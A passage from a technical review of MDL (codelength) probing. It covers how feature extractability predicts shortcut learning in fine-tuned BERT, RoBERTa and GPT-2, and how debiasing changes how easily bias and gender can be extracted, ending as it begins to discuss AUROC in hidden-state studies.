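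The mismatch between what probes can read and what a model uses can go both ways. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recover little about the count from the vectors for the parts of the image that contain objects, but swapping in vectors from another image changes the network's answer. In the final layer, probes can read the count accurately from the vectors for those parts, but swapping them no longer changes the answer.

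Tiwari and colleagues tested a probe that predicts whether Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, will answer "true" or "false". They split the model's vectors into thousands of smaller features. Removing 54 features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's output changed 27% of the answers. Removing 54 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap was smaller (12.2% and 8.5%, with 28 features) when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half.

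These experiments didn't measure codelength, but it has the same limitation, because it also comes from training a separate classifier.

### Two features that predict the same label

A different question is which of the available features a model will adopt during fine-tuning. Lovering and colleagues start from a known failure of BERT. After fine-tuning on MNLI, it takes "the lawyer followed the judge" to imply "the judge followed the lawyer", because the sentences share all their words. In the training data, 90% of the pairs with such an overlap are labeled "entailment". Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT with more than 90% accuracy, so BERT does contain the information needed to avoid the mistake.

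To study this, they made 20 tasks in which a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Each task has a target feature, which determines the label, and a spurious feature, which usually occurs with it. In this example, the target is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is that the noun just before the verb is singular:

| Group | Sentence | Target | Spurious | Grammatical? |
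|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | yes | yes | yes |
| Neither | The piano teachers of the lawyers wounds the handyman. | no | no | no |
| Spurious only | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. | no | yes | no |

If the training data contains only the first two groups, either feature predicts every label. Lovering and colleagues started with 2,000 sentences, half from each of these groups, and introduced counterexamples from the third group at rates from 0 to 50%. For each task, they recorded the lowest rate at which the model's F-score on test sentences exceeded 0.99.

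Before this fine-tuning, they measured the online codelength of each feature. For the spurious feature, the model had to tell "spurious only" sentences from "neither" sentences, which differ in the spurious feature but not in the target. For the target, it had to tell "spurious only" from "both". The relative MDL is the first codelength divided by the second:

relative MDL = MDL(spurious) / MDL(target)

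A value above 1 means that the target is easier to extract.

Unlike Voita and Titov, they didn't freeze the model when measuring these codelengths, so the result is closer to Yogatama and colleagues' measure of how quickly a whole system learns than to a measure of what a small probe can extract from fixed vectors.

### How well did codelength predict the choice?

The table shows rank correlations with the rate of counterexamples that a model needed. GloVe refers to an LSTM that takes context-independent word vectors as input, and T5 is another pretrained language model.

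| Model | Relative MDL | Spurious feature's codelength alone | Target's codelength alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GloVe | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The negative correlations in the first column mean that models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was relatively easy to extract. For tasks with a high relative MDL, models followed the target even without counterexamples.

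For most of the models, much of the predictive power comes from the spurious feature. With RoBERTa, the spurious feature's codelength predicts the result almost as well as the ratio does, while the target's codelength predicts very little. The target's codelength has the weakest correlation for every model except T5, which makes it less serious an objection that some correlation could be built into the experiment. That could happen because a fine-tuned model has to separate "spurious only" from "both" to handle the counterexamples, and the target's codelength measures exactly this.

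In an online summary of the work, Lovering and colleagues instead correlate relative MDL with the average F-score over all rates of counterexamples. The correlation is 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5, but only 0.14 for GloVe. GPT-2 moves from the weakest correlation to the third strongest, so the order of the models isn't very reliable. The GloVe system learned only 11 of the 20 target features when tested on them in isolation.

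The 20 tasks aren't fully independent either. They cover three points of English grammar (agreement, words such as "ever" that need a negative context, and sentences with a missing object), and several tasks share a target feature. The rate of counterexamples could take only seven values, which means many tasks must have the same rate as another task.

### Would accuracy have predicted it too?

Accuracy after full training couldn't have been used to rank these tasks for BERT or T5, because both models exceeded 99% on all 20 target features in isolation. Yet the models needed much more evidence to adopt some features than others. The accuracy of a probe on frozen vectors might have varied more, but Lovering and colleagues didn't test one.

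They did try the area under the validation loss curve, which is closely related to the online codelength. Its ratio correlates with the required rate at −0.81 for T5, −0.72 for RoBERTa, −0.64 for BERT and −0.56 for GPT-2. For GloVe, the correlation disappears (0.02). So for the four pretrained models, the prediction seems to depend on measuring how quickly a feature is learned, but not on the exact formula for codelength.

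*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) also distinguishes being able to extract a linguistic feature from preferring to use it. It checks that RoBERTa can learn the features, then fine-tunes the model on data that fits both a linguistic rule and a surface rule, such as whether "the" comes before "a". Pretraining can make the model prefer the linguistic rule, but this takes a lot of data. A probe that only tests whether a feature can be extracted would miss this preference.

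Sometimes, however, probe accuracy alone leads to the same conclusion as compression. *ALVIN* (2024), which proposes a way to choose training examples for labelling, probes models for two shortcuts, word overlap and negation, in tasks like MNLI. Earlier selection methods increased both compression and probe accuracy for these shortcuts, while ALVIN had the lowest values of both.

### Shortcuts in question answering

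In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) applied the online code to more realistic tasks. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions where several shortcuts all worked, then tested them on questions where only one did.

When the models had to mark an answer in a passage, they relied most on the shortcut of choosing an answer from the first sentence. On the NaturalQuestions dataset, BERT's codelength was 6,280 bits for examples where only this shortcut worked, 12,240 bits where only matching words with the question worked, and 11,760 bits where only matching the type of answer worked. On SQuAD, BERT's codelength was also shortest for the first-sentence shortcut. RoBERTa's was shorter for word matching (3,730 bits) than for the first-sentence shortcut (4,220 bits), although it still relied more on the first-sentence shortcut.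 For multiple-choice questions, the shortcut that the models relied on more had the shorter codelength for both models on both datasets.

Shinoda and colleagues found that easier shortcuts needed a smaller share of counterexamples, which seems to contradict Lovering and colleagues. The performance gap between questions with and without the shortcut closed when counterexamples made up 70% of the data for the first-sentence shortcut, 80% for words associated with correct options and 90% for word overlap with the passage. For word matching and answer types in SQuAD, the gap remained at almost every share of counterexamples.

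The two studies use different criteria, which may explain the contradiction. A question whose answer is in the most similar sentence may be easier even for a model that doesn't use word matching as a shortcut. The gap in scores would then remain no matter how many counterexamples the training data contained. Lovering and colleagues required nearly perfect performance on artificial sentences, where differences in difficulty are less of a problem.

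### Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether the pattern also holds when a model learns from rewards instead of labels. They gave GPT-2 the beginnings of film reviews and rewarded it for writing a positive continuation if the prompt contained a target feature, and a negative one otherwise. Another model scored the sentiment.

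In one task, the target feature was a rating of at least 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating. A prompt starting with "8/10 review:" has both features, and one starting with "3/10:" has neither.

They used the same two probing datasets as Lovering and colleagues. "Spurious only" and "neither" prompts give the codelength of the spurious feature, while "spurious only" and "both" prompts give that of the target. They averaged over five random seeds. The table includes six of their ten comparisons, four about sentiment and two from a second set about toxicity:

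| Target and spurious feature | Set | MDL(spurious), bits | MDL(target), bits | Relative MDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces; initial dash | Sentiment | 171 | 907 | 0.19 |
| Even number of spaces; initial dash | Toxicity | 245 | 829 | 0.29 |
| High rating; the word "review" | Sentiment | 117 | 207 | 0.57 |
| The word "film"; an initial "A" | Sentiment | 113 | 174 | 0.65 |
| Initial dash; even number of spaces | Toxicity | 851 | 249 | 3.42 |
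| Initial dash; even number of spaces | Sentiment | 897 | 159 | 5.64 |

A relative MDL of 0.29 means that extracting the dash takes less than a third as many bits as extracting the number of spaces, so GPT-2 should rely on the dash, which is spurious in that task. In the task with a relative MDL of 3.42, the dash is the target feature and the number of spaces is spurious.

Cruz and colleagues tested which feature GPT-2 had learned by giving it prompts with only one of the two. A model that relies on the spurious feature writes the wrong sentiment for these prompts and gets a low reward. When training included no counterexamples, the average reward on these prompts rose with the relative MDL, so GPT-2 relied more on the spurious feature when the relative MDL was lower. Cruz and colleagues describe the correlations as statistically significant but give no coefficient in the text.

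Counterexamples helped, and tasks with lower ratios needed more of them. To get a high reward on "spurious only" prompts, GPT-2 needed 1% counterexamples in the "film" task, 5% in the rating task and 50% in the sentiment task about spaces.

GPT-2's reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text every time. That earns a high reward on "spurious only" prompts without using the target, so the 50% result doesn't mean that GPT-2 had learned to count spaces.

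Some of the evidence is also less informative than it looks. Cruz and colleagues designed one feature, the number of spaces, to be practically impossible to extract, so the most extreme tasks mainly show that GPT-2 doesn't use a feature it can hardly detect. They also left out training runs that failed to get a high reward on prompts with neither feature. For a larger GPT-2, they reused the smaller model's codelengths.

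We can't compare relative MDL between studies. Lovering and colleagues and Cruz and colleagues both ran a synthetic test in which the target feature was a repeated symbol at the start of a sequence and the spurious feature was the presence of the symbol 2. Relative MDL was 0.002 for Lovering and colleagues' LSTM, with 50,000 possible symbols, and 0.53 for Cruz and colleagues' small transformer, with 10 symbols. Some of the LSTM's codelengths were longer than the uniform code because it overfitted the small early blocks.

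### When should more data change the choice?

Marty and colleagues explain these preferences with the two-part code. If learning works like finding the shortest code, a network should switch from a simple feature to a more predictive one where their codelengths cross. With n labels, this happens at

n = (extra bits to describe the complex solution) / (bits it saves per label)

In one test, a network has to decide whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. The digit's colour predicts the answer 75% of the time, and its shape always does. Using colour leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, and using shape ideally leaves none. If shape took 4,000 more bits to describe, the switch from colour to shape should come at about 4,900 labels. If colour were right 90% of the time, the switch should come at about 8,500, because shape would then save only 0.47 bits per label.

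More data doesn't always lead a network to rely on the feature we want it to use. In a second test, 15% of the labels disagree with the digit's shape, and colour helps predict the label only when combined with which of two groups the image comes from. A pattern of pixels along the edge identifies the group, but there are 100 such patterns to memorise. The network should rely on shape when it has a moderate amount of data, but with much more it should memorise the patterns, because they let it predict the labels that disagree with shape. It would then fail on images from a new group.

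To test the theory, Marty and colleagues first trained networks on images in which only one feature was informative. They used the online code to measure the description length of each solution, and the solution's loss on ordinary test images to measure the bits per label. They then trained networks on ordinary images and shuffled one feature at a time to see which mattered most for accuracy. The predicted and observed switching points were close, hence the high correlation mentioned earlier. However, the theory predicts a sudden switch between features, and the networks switched gradually. The networks were also small MLPs that learned from pixels, so the result doesn't show that pretrained language models follow the same rule.

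The theory can still help explain the experiments on grammar. Without counterexamples, the target and spurious features both predict every label, so the theory predicts that the model will use the one with the shorter description. In a dataset of 2,000 sentences, a model that uses only the spurious feature needs at least 21 extra bits to encode the labels if 0.1% of the sentences are counterexamples, 142 bits at 1% and 752 bits at 10%. The model should use the target feature once this penalty is larger than the extra bits needed to describe that feature.

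On this account, the difference between the two codelengths should matter, not their ratio. Lovering and colleagues tried both and found nearly the same correlations. With BERT, the correlation is −0.84 for the difference and −0.82 for the ratio, and with RoBERTa, it is −0.73 for the difference and −0.74 for the ratio. We can't tell from their data which is the better predictor.

### What if researchers change the extractability?

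Lovering and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Another factor, such as how often the feature occurs in the pretraining text, might shorten its codelength and, independently, make the model more likely to use it after fine-tuning. To rule this out, researchers would have to change a feature's extractability while keeping everything else the same.

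Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested this with artificial data in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They gave networks two features and made one easier to extract by multiplying its values, which doesn't change how well it predicts the label. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks preferred the amplified one. With enough amplification, the networks relied too heavily on it even when it was less predictive. An image network likewise relied too heavily on the colour of a circle when the circle was four times as large as a square that carried a more predictive feature.

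This is stronger evidence of a causal effect than a correlation between tasks would be. But Hermann and colleagues changed the networks' inputs, not the representations of a pretrained model, and didn't use codelength to measure the effect. The bias was also relatively small in linear models and larger in deeper models.

Lovering and colleagues suggest training language models on an intermediate task before the final fine-tuning to make a feature easier to extract. If this shortened the target feature's codelength and the model then needed fewer counterexamples, the causal claim would be more convincing. The intermediate training could also change other things about the model, so the experiment would need a comparison model with the same amount of extra training but no change in the target feature's codelength.

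## What has it shown about removing bias from representations?

Training a model to make less biased predictions often leaves the bias in its representations, sometimes in a form that is easier to extract. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found this for shortcuts such as word overlap in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. Later studies found methods that lower compression, both for these shortcuts and for gender. But lower compression only means that the information is harder for a particular probe to extract, and the information may still be there.

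### Debiased models that encode more of the bias

Mendelson and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, SNLI and FEVER. SNLI poses the same task as MNLI and has the same word-overlap shortcut. In FEVER, a model decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. In all three datasets, sentences or claims that contain a word such as "nobody" or "never" are often contradicted or refuted.

The debiasing methods tested use a second, weak model that learns the shortcut. The main model learns less from examples that the weak model gets right. One method, debiased focal loss, multiplies the loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the weak model's probability for the correct label. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01, while an example with p = 0.2 gets 0.64.

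After fine-tuning, they froze each model and trained a linear probe to tell whether a sentence pair contained the shortcut. Half of the pairs contained it, so the uniform code takes 1 bit per label. The table shows online compression, and its last column gives the range over six to eight debiased models. A "subsequence" is a second sentence that appears word for word inside the first.

| Dataset and shortcut | Pretrained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT | Debiased models |
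|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, word overlap | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.6–4.9 |
| MNLI, subsequence | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.9–4.7 |
| MNLI, negation | 1.57 | 2.42 | 2.60–2.85 |
| SNLI, word overlap | 2.2 | 4.6 | 4.1–5.8 |
| SNLI, subsequence | 2.2 | 5.4 | 4.4–6.7 |
| SNLI, negation | 2.01 | 3.48 | 4.41–5.24 |
| FEVER, negation | 1.64 | 2.97 | 3.00–3.31 |

Ordinary fine-tuning already makes the shortcuts easier to extract, and debiasing usually makes them easier still. The exceptions are two methods on SNLI that lowered compression for overlap and subsequences. On FEVER, some of the increases in compression are smaller than the variation between random seeds.

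The predictions did improve on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs on which the overlap shortcuts fail. On its non-entailed subsequence pairs, accuracy was 6.5% for ordinary BERT and 57.6% for the best debiased model. That model also had the highest compression for subsequences on MNLI.

Mendelson and Belinkov argue that the more successfully a method debiases the predictions, the easier the bias is to extract. Across the debiased models, the correlation was positive in six of seven cases (0.29 to 0.76) and negative for negation on MNLI (−0.26). With only six to eight models in each case, none of these correlations is significant at the 5% level. Their better evidence is that both overlap shortcuts became steadily easier to extract on MNLI as they raised γ from 1 to 4 in one method.

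### Why would debiasing make a bias easier to extract?

Mendelson and Belinkov point out that the extra information isn't necessarily bad. A model that understands negation has to notice the word "not", and their probe only tests whether such a word is present.

Another possible reason, which they didn't test, is how debiased focal loss weights examples. It gives the most weight to those where the shortcut fails, such as sentence pairs with high word overlap but no entailment. Among the heavily weighted examples, overlap is evidence against entailment, so the model can still benefit from detecting it, although it has to draw a different conclusion.

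They checked whether debiasing makes everything easier to extract by probing for nine linguistic properties, such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural. Average compression was higher in the debiased models for all nine. For eight, the increase was only about 1 to 7%, compared with 34% for word overlap on MNLI. The ninth, sentence length, varied too much between seeds to interpret. So most of the increase seems specific to the biases.

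### A random network that scores 1.4

The compression and accuracy figures for one of their baselines are inconsistent. For word overlap on MNLI, a BERT with random weights has a compression of 1.4, or 0.71 bits per label, but its probe is right only 59.7% of the time. A well-calibrated probe with this accuracy would need at least 0.81 bits per label, because the uncertainty about a yes-or-no label, in bits, is at least twice the probability of guessing it wrong.

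The likely cause is a mismatch in units. If the software measured the uniform code in bits and the probe's loss in nats, a probe that had learned nothing would seem to have a compression of 1/0.693 = 1.44. The random network's values on all the two-class tasks are close to this, between 1.37 and 1.48.

If so, the true values are about 31% lower. For overlap on MNLI, compression would be 2.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.5 to 3.4 after debiasing. The order of the models and the percentage increases would stay the same. But to tell whether a bias is gone, readers would have to compare the reported figure with 1.44 instead of 1.

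### A method that lowers compression

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, tried to change the representations directly. Their method, debiasing contrastive learning (DCT), pulls an example's vector towards those of examples with the same label but a dissimilar bias, and pushes it away from those of examples with a different label but a similar bias. For instance, an entailed pair with word overlap should end up near entailed pairs without overlap.

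They used the same probing tasks and measure:

| Dataset and shortcut | Fine-tuned BERT | Three other debiasing methods | DCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, word overlap | 3.29 | 3.68–4.34 | 2.79 |
| MNLI, subsequence | 3.21 | 3.66–4.03 | 2.76 |
| MNLI, negation | 2.44 | 2.47–2.70 | 1.88 |
| SNLI, word overlap | 4.39 | 4.72–5.20 | 3.14 |
| SNLI, subsequence | 5.10 | 5.14–5.67 | 3.44 |
| SNLI, negation | 4.08 | 4.17–4.78 | 2.25 |
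| FEVER, negation | 2.57 | 2.68–2.82 | 2.21 |

DCT reduced compression, while the other three methods increased it in every row, much as Mendelson and Belinkov had found. DCT also had the highest accuracy on HANS, at 68.3%, compared with 61.2% for ordinary BERT and 64.9 to 67.3% for the other methods. A model can therefore become less dependent on a shortcut without the shortcut becoming easier to extract from its representations.

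DCT didn't remove the shortcuts, though. A linear probe could still detect word overlap in MNLI with 85% accuracy. Every DCT value is also higher than pretrained BERT's in the earlier table, so DCT seems to undo only part of what fine-tuning adds.

The two studies had conflicting results for confidence regularisation, which trains the main model to copy a teacher that is less confident on biased examples. For overlap on SNLI, the method lowered compression from 4.6 to 4.2 in one study and raised it from 4.39 to 5.20 in the other. This may be because the studies used different weak models to detect the bias.

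### Scrubbing gender, race and age

Researchers have also used codelength to test whether demographic information has been removed. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) passed BERT's vectors through a small network called a scrubber. They trained a discriminator to predict a protected attribute, such as gender, from the scrubber's output, and trained BERT and the scrubber to make those predictions as uncertain as possible. A separate classifier used the same output for the actual task.

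A discriminator that performs at chance isn't enough, because Elazar and Goldberg had found in 2018 that a newly trained classifier could still recover the attribute. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore trained a new probe after the scrubbing and measured its online codelength. Here a longer code is better. The table shows four of their nine tests. The paper doesn't state the unit, but the numbers appear to be in thousands of bits:

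| Data and attribute | Uniform code | Pretrained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT | Scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 257 | 27.6 | 448.9 | 449.5 |
| OpenSub dialogue, gender | 210 | 192.4 | 311.9 | 373.7 |
| DIAL tweets, race | 166 | 242.6 | 176.2 | 290.6 |
| PAN16 tweets, gender | 160 | 300.5 | 267.6 | 313.9 |

For the DIAL tweets, fine-tuning BERT to classify sentiment made the author's race easier to extract, and scrubbing reversed this. For the biographies, fine-tuning BERT to predict occupations accounted for nearly all of the increase, and scrubbing added only 0.1%, though the probe's F1 score for gender fell further, from 62.3 to 57.1.

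All the scrubbed codelengths in the table are longer than the uniform code, so Alice would do better to send the labels without a probe. The excess would be even larger if the unit were nats. The probe, an off-the-shelf MLP, was probably overconfident. Its default settings don't stop training when performance on held-out data gets worse. Once a codelength exceeds the uniform code, extra bits show only that the probe is confidently wrong more often. On the PAN16 tweets, even the codelength for pretrained BERT is far longer than the uniform code, although the probe's F1 of 60.9 suggests that the vectors do contain some information about gender.

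Another of their experiments makes it less clear what the increase means. On PAN16 tweets labeled for both age and gender, fine-tuned BERT had a codelength of 192.0 for gender. Scrubbing gender raised it to 216.8, but scrubbing only age raised it to 218.7. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues interpret the increase for each attribute as a sign that scrubbing protects it. But unless age and gender are closely linked in these vectors, much of the increase seems to have little to do with which attribute is scrubbed.

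### Does gender compression track biased behaviour?

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, compared compression with models' behavior. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict a person's occupation from a biography, using the original training data or one of three altered versions. Scrubbing deleted first names and words such as "she" and "husband". Subsampling dropped examples, and oversampling repeated them, until each occupation had as many women as men.

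A linear probe then predicted the person's gender from the representation of the biography. To measure biased behaviour, they calculated the difference between the shares of women and men that the model classified correctly in each occupation. The table adds these differences up over all occupations:

| Training data | Gender compression | Total gap | Total gap after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
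| Original | 4.12 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 2.15 | 2.59 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 1.60 | 2.16 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 2.02 | 1.99 |

Subsampling reduced the gap most but hardly changed compression. Orgad and colleagues suspected that subsampling had mainly changed the classification layer on top of RoBERTa. To test this, they froze RoBERTa and trained a new classification layer on the original data. Most of the gap returned in the subsampled model, while the scrubbed model's gap stayed about the same. After retraining, ranking the models by total gap gave the same order as ranking them by compression.

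However, compression doesn't predict every measure of bias equally well. For example, after retraining, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women was 0.70 for the subsampled model and 0.71 for the scrubbed one, although the subsampled model had twice the compression.

They also trained a classification layer on pretrained RoBERTa without changing RoBERTa itself. Subsampling the data cut this correlation from 0.84 to 0.16, although the representations were identical, with a compression of 10.12. Compression therefore can't detect a change in behaviour that happens entirely in the classification layer, but it can indicate that the bias may return if someone reuses the representations with a new classifier.

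Not all the compressible gender information comes from training. RoBERTa with random weights had a compression of 5.61, higher than that of the model fine-tuned on the original biographies. Words such as "he" and "she" in the text are probably enough for a probe to find gender in the untrained model's representations.

### Compression against another internal measure

For coreference, Orgad and colleagues used sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was busy" and compared performance when the pronoun matched the occupation's gender stereotype and when it didn't. They masked the pronouns before probing for the occupation's stereotypical gender. Adding copies of the training examples with male entities replaced by female ones lowered compression from 1.98 to 1.50 and the F1 gap between the two cases from 6.6 to 2.3 points. Removing names without adding such copies lowered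 neither.

They compared compression with CEAT, which measures whether words about careers and families are closer to male or female names in the representations. These figures show how much of the variation in biased behaviour each explains:

| Task and model | Compression, before retraining | Compression, after | CEAT, before | CEAT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gap in F1 (RoBERTa) | 82% | 71% | 25% | 0.5% |
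| Occupations, nine measures (RoBERTa) | 0.1–35% | 5–57% | 0.6–8% | 0.1–5% |
| Occupations, nine measures (DeBERTa) | 0–8% | 0.4–25% | 0–15% | 0.6–15% |

Compression does much better on coreference. But the models there form two groups, because the two training sets with swapped genders gave similar results, as did the two without. Much of the 82% reflects the difference between these groups, so that figure doesn't show that compression can detect finer differences.

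Compression's advantage is weaker on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. Before retraining, CEAT explained more of the variation than compression on six of the nine measures. The comparison also favours compression, as Orgad and colleagues partly acknowledge, because they measured compression on the same data as the behaviour but took the word vectors for CEAT from Reddit comments.

They suggest that social biases may respond to debiasing differently from the shortcuts that Mendelson and Belinkov studied. The type of intervention could also matter. Oversampling and debiased focal loss both give more weight to examples that go against the usual pattern, and both raised compression. Scrubbing removes the gendered words from the training data, so encoding gender helps the model less.

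### When the bias is somewhere else

A system's bias may also have little to do with the gender information in its representations. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 25 retrievers from 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their random seeds. A retriever turns a query and documents into vectors and ranks the documents by how well their vectors match the query's.

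Retrieval training raised compression for gender by 4 to 12 points (9 to 47%), depending on the seed, and for occupation by 19 to 38%. Compression varied widely among the original BERT models but much less among the retrievers. The retrievers' performance still varied a lot from seed to seed, and on most benchmarks it was only weakly related to compression. However, retrievers with higher gender compression did better on queries that required information about gender.

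They then removed gender with iterative nullspace projection, which deletes the directions that a linear probe uses and repeats the process on what remains. Gender compression fell to 1.4. Performance dropped by 5 points on the gendered queries and stayed the same on neutral ones, so the retrievers had been using gender information.

But the difference in performance between queries about women and queries about men didn't shrink. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that this bias comes from the queries, the documents or both. For example, articles about women might be less informative. Compression correctly showed that gender had become hard to extract, but they couldn't infer from this whether the system would treat the two groups of queries equally.

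### Can we compare compression between these studies?

Compression values from different studies are mostly not comparable, even when the labels are the same. Three of the studies probed pretrained models for gender on the same collection of biographies. Orgad and colleagues report a compression of 10.1 for RoBERTa, using a linear probe and fewer than 100,000 biographies. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give a codelength for BERT that implies a compression of about 9, using an MLP and 257,000 biographies. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues report increases that imply compressions of roughly 25 to 45 for their BERT models, using 256,000 biographies. The models, probes and numbers of labels all differ, and compression usually rises with dataset size, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the representations.

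The two most comparable studies, by Lyu and colleagues and by Mendelson and Belinkov, use the same probing tasks and measure, but their values for ordinary fine-tuned BERT differ (4.08 and 3.48 for negation on SNLI). It is therefore safest to compare models within one study.

Orgad and colleagues used Mendelson and Belinkov's probing software, which may mix units, so their values may be too high by the same factor. If the retriever study's values are too high for the same reason, its value of 1.4 after removal means the probe found no information about gender.

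### What does a fall in compression prove?

A short code is good evidence that information is present, because the savings relative to the label entropy can't exceed the mutual information between the representation and the labels. For negation on MNLI, DCT's compression of 1.88 falls to about 1.3 when corrected for the suspected mix of units. The probe still saves about 0.23 bits per label, which it couldn't do if DCT had removed the information.

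A long code doesn't prove that the gender information is gone, because a different probe might give a shorter one. Suppose two numbers in each vector are +1 or −1 at random, and a person is a woman exactly when the two are equal. A linear probe can't save any bits, so its compression is 1 at best. A small MLP could learn the rule from a few examples and then predict gender perfectly. This matters most for methods that target linear classifiers, such as iterative nullspace projection, and for tests that use only a linear probe.

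The average codelength can also be high even when some people's gender is still obvious. Suppose it is 0.85 bits per label after scrubbing. A probe might predict everybody's gender with 72% confidence, or it might predict gender with certainty for 15% of people and with 50% confidence for the rest. The compression is 1.18 in both cases, but only in the second does the representation fully reveal some people's gender.

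## Who uses the method today, and how should a result be reported?

Researchers have used MDL probing since 2020 to compare language models and their layers, to look for social biases and, more recently, to test explanations of a model's answers. In linguistic work, codelength has mostly led to the same conclusions as accuracy. Two 2026 studies of hidden states, the representations inside large language models, score their probes with measures other than codelength, partly for good reasons. Anyone who reports a codelength should also report several other numbers, because a probe can reach a compression of 3.5 without learning anything from the representation.

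### Linguistic studies after 2020

Zhang and colleagues studied how much training text RoBERTa models need to represent grammar and meaning. They scored probes on ten tasks by both F1 and codelength.

Measured by F1, the models made 90% of their overall improvement within the first 20 million words. The syntactic tasks reached 90% at about 10 million, while the semantic tasks were still improving slightly after 100 million. Codelength followed much the same curve, with the syntactic tasks again improving earlier, so F1 alone would have led to the same conclusion.

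F1 was more informative than codelength on Winograd sentences, which require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. F1 rose clearly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words, which suggests that learning common sense takes far more text than learning grammar, though F1 was noisy here too. The codelengths followed no clear curve, probably because the probes failed to learn the task.

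The model codelength might have provided information that F1 doesn't. On many tasks it began to fall once the language models had been trained on enough text, perhaps because the property had become more regular and so easier to learn. On other tasks it didn't fall, and Zhang and colleagues drew no conclusion from this measure.

Codelength didn't have an advantage in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* either, where F1 distinguished more of the translation models. It mattered more in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, which compares the layers of BERT, ELECTRA and XLNet. Earlier studies had let a probe mix all the layers and compared the weights it gave them, but those weights also depend on the size of the numbers in each layer. The paper used codelength to replace these weights, rather than accuracy, and found that linguistic information was easiest to extract from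 deeper layers in ELECTRA and from earlier ones in XLNet.

### Can an explanation predict what a model did?

The online code also works on inputs that aren't hidden states. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* applies it to highlight explanations, which score each token of the input (a word or part of a word) by how much it influenced the model's answer. The paper first appeared in October 2025 and is now a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

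In the tests, a model answers a question after reading a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. For example, one passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it has used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it has relied on memory. A useful explanation should let someone tell which source the model used.

The probe's inputs are the five highest importance scores in the passage, and its label is "passage" or "memory". When there are two passages, the probe gets five scores from each and predicts which passage the answer came from. The probe is a two-layer MLP that trains first on 10% of the data and then in batches of ten as the online code proceeds. The result is the number of bits per label, averaged over ten random orders. Fewer bits mean the explanation is a better guide to what the model did.

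The framework compares four ways of computing the scores, on five models and four datasets:

- **Feature ablation** replaces one token at a time with a blank and measures how much the model's support for its answer drops.
- **Integrated gradients** measures how sensitive the answer is to each token while the input changes gradually from blanks to the real text.
- **Attention** takes the weights of one attention head in the last layer. An attention head is a component that determines how much the model draws on each token.
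- **MechLight** searches all layers for the head that most favours the model's answer over the alternative, and uses that head's weights.

The codelengths appear only in charts, but they follow the same trends as a second measure, the share of uncertainty about the label that the scores remove, so using codelength didn't change the overall ranking of the methods. With one contradictory passage, feature ablation typically removed 19.8% of the uncertainty and MechLight 16.5%, while the other two methods removed about 9%. With two passages, MechLight removed 24.9% and feature ablation 17.9%.

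Reporting the codelengths as numbers would still help, because the percentages are hard to trust. They are calculated by treating the share of each label among an example's five nearest neighbours as that label's probability. With so few neighbours, even random labels look partly predictable. If the labels are split evenly and the scores contain no information, the average uncertainty is 0.83 bits instead of 1, an apparent reduction of 17%. Two of the methods show reductions well below 17%, so the software may differ from the description. The online code doesn't have this problem, because no probe can be expected to encode new random labels in less than 1 bit each.

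The formula counts every label, but the probe trains on 10% of the data before the coding starts, so it is unclear whether the codelengths include those labels. If they don't, sending those labels with the uniform code would add the same amount to all four methods, about 0.1 bits per label, and their order wouldn't change.

All four methods take the model's answer as given when they compute the scores, and MechLight looks for a different head depending on whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. The probe may partly be detecting which head MechLight looked for. A short code shows that someone could infer the source of the answer from the scores, but not that the scores describe how the model arrived at it.

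### What two recent hidden-state studies report

Studies that use hidden states to detect something often report AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, no matter how rare the positives are.

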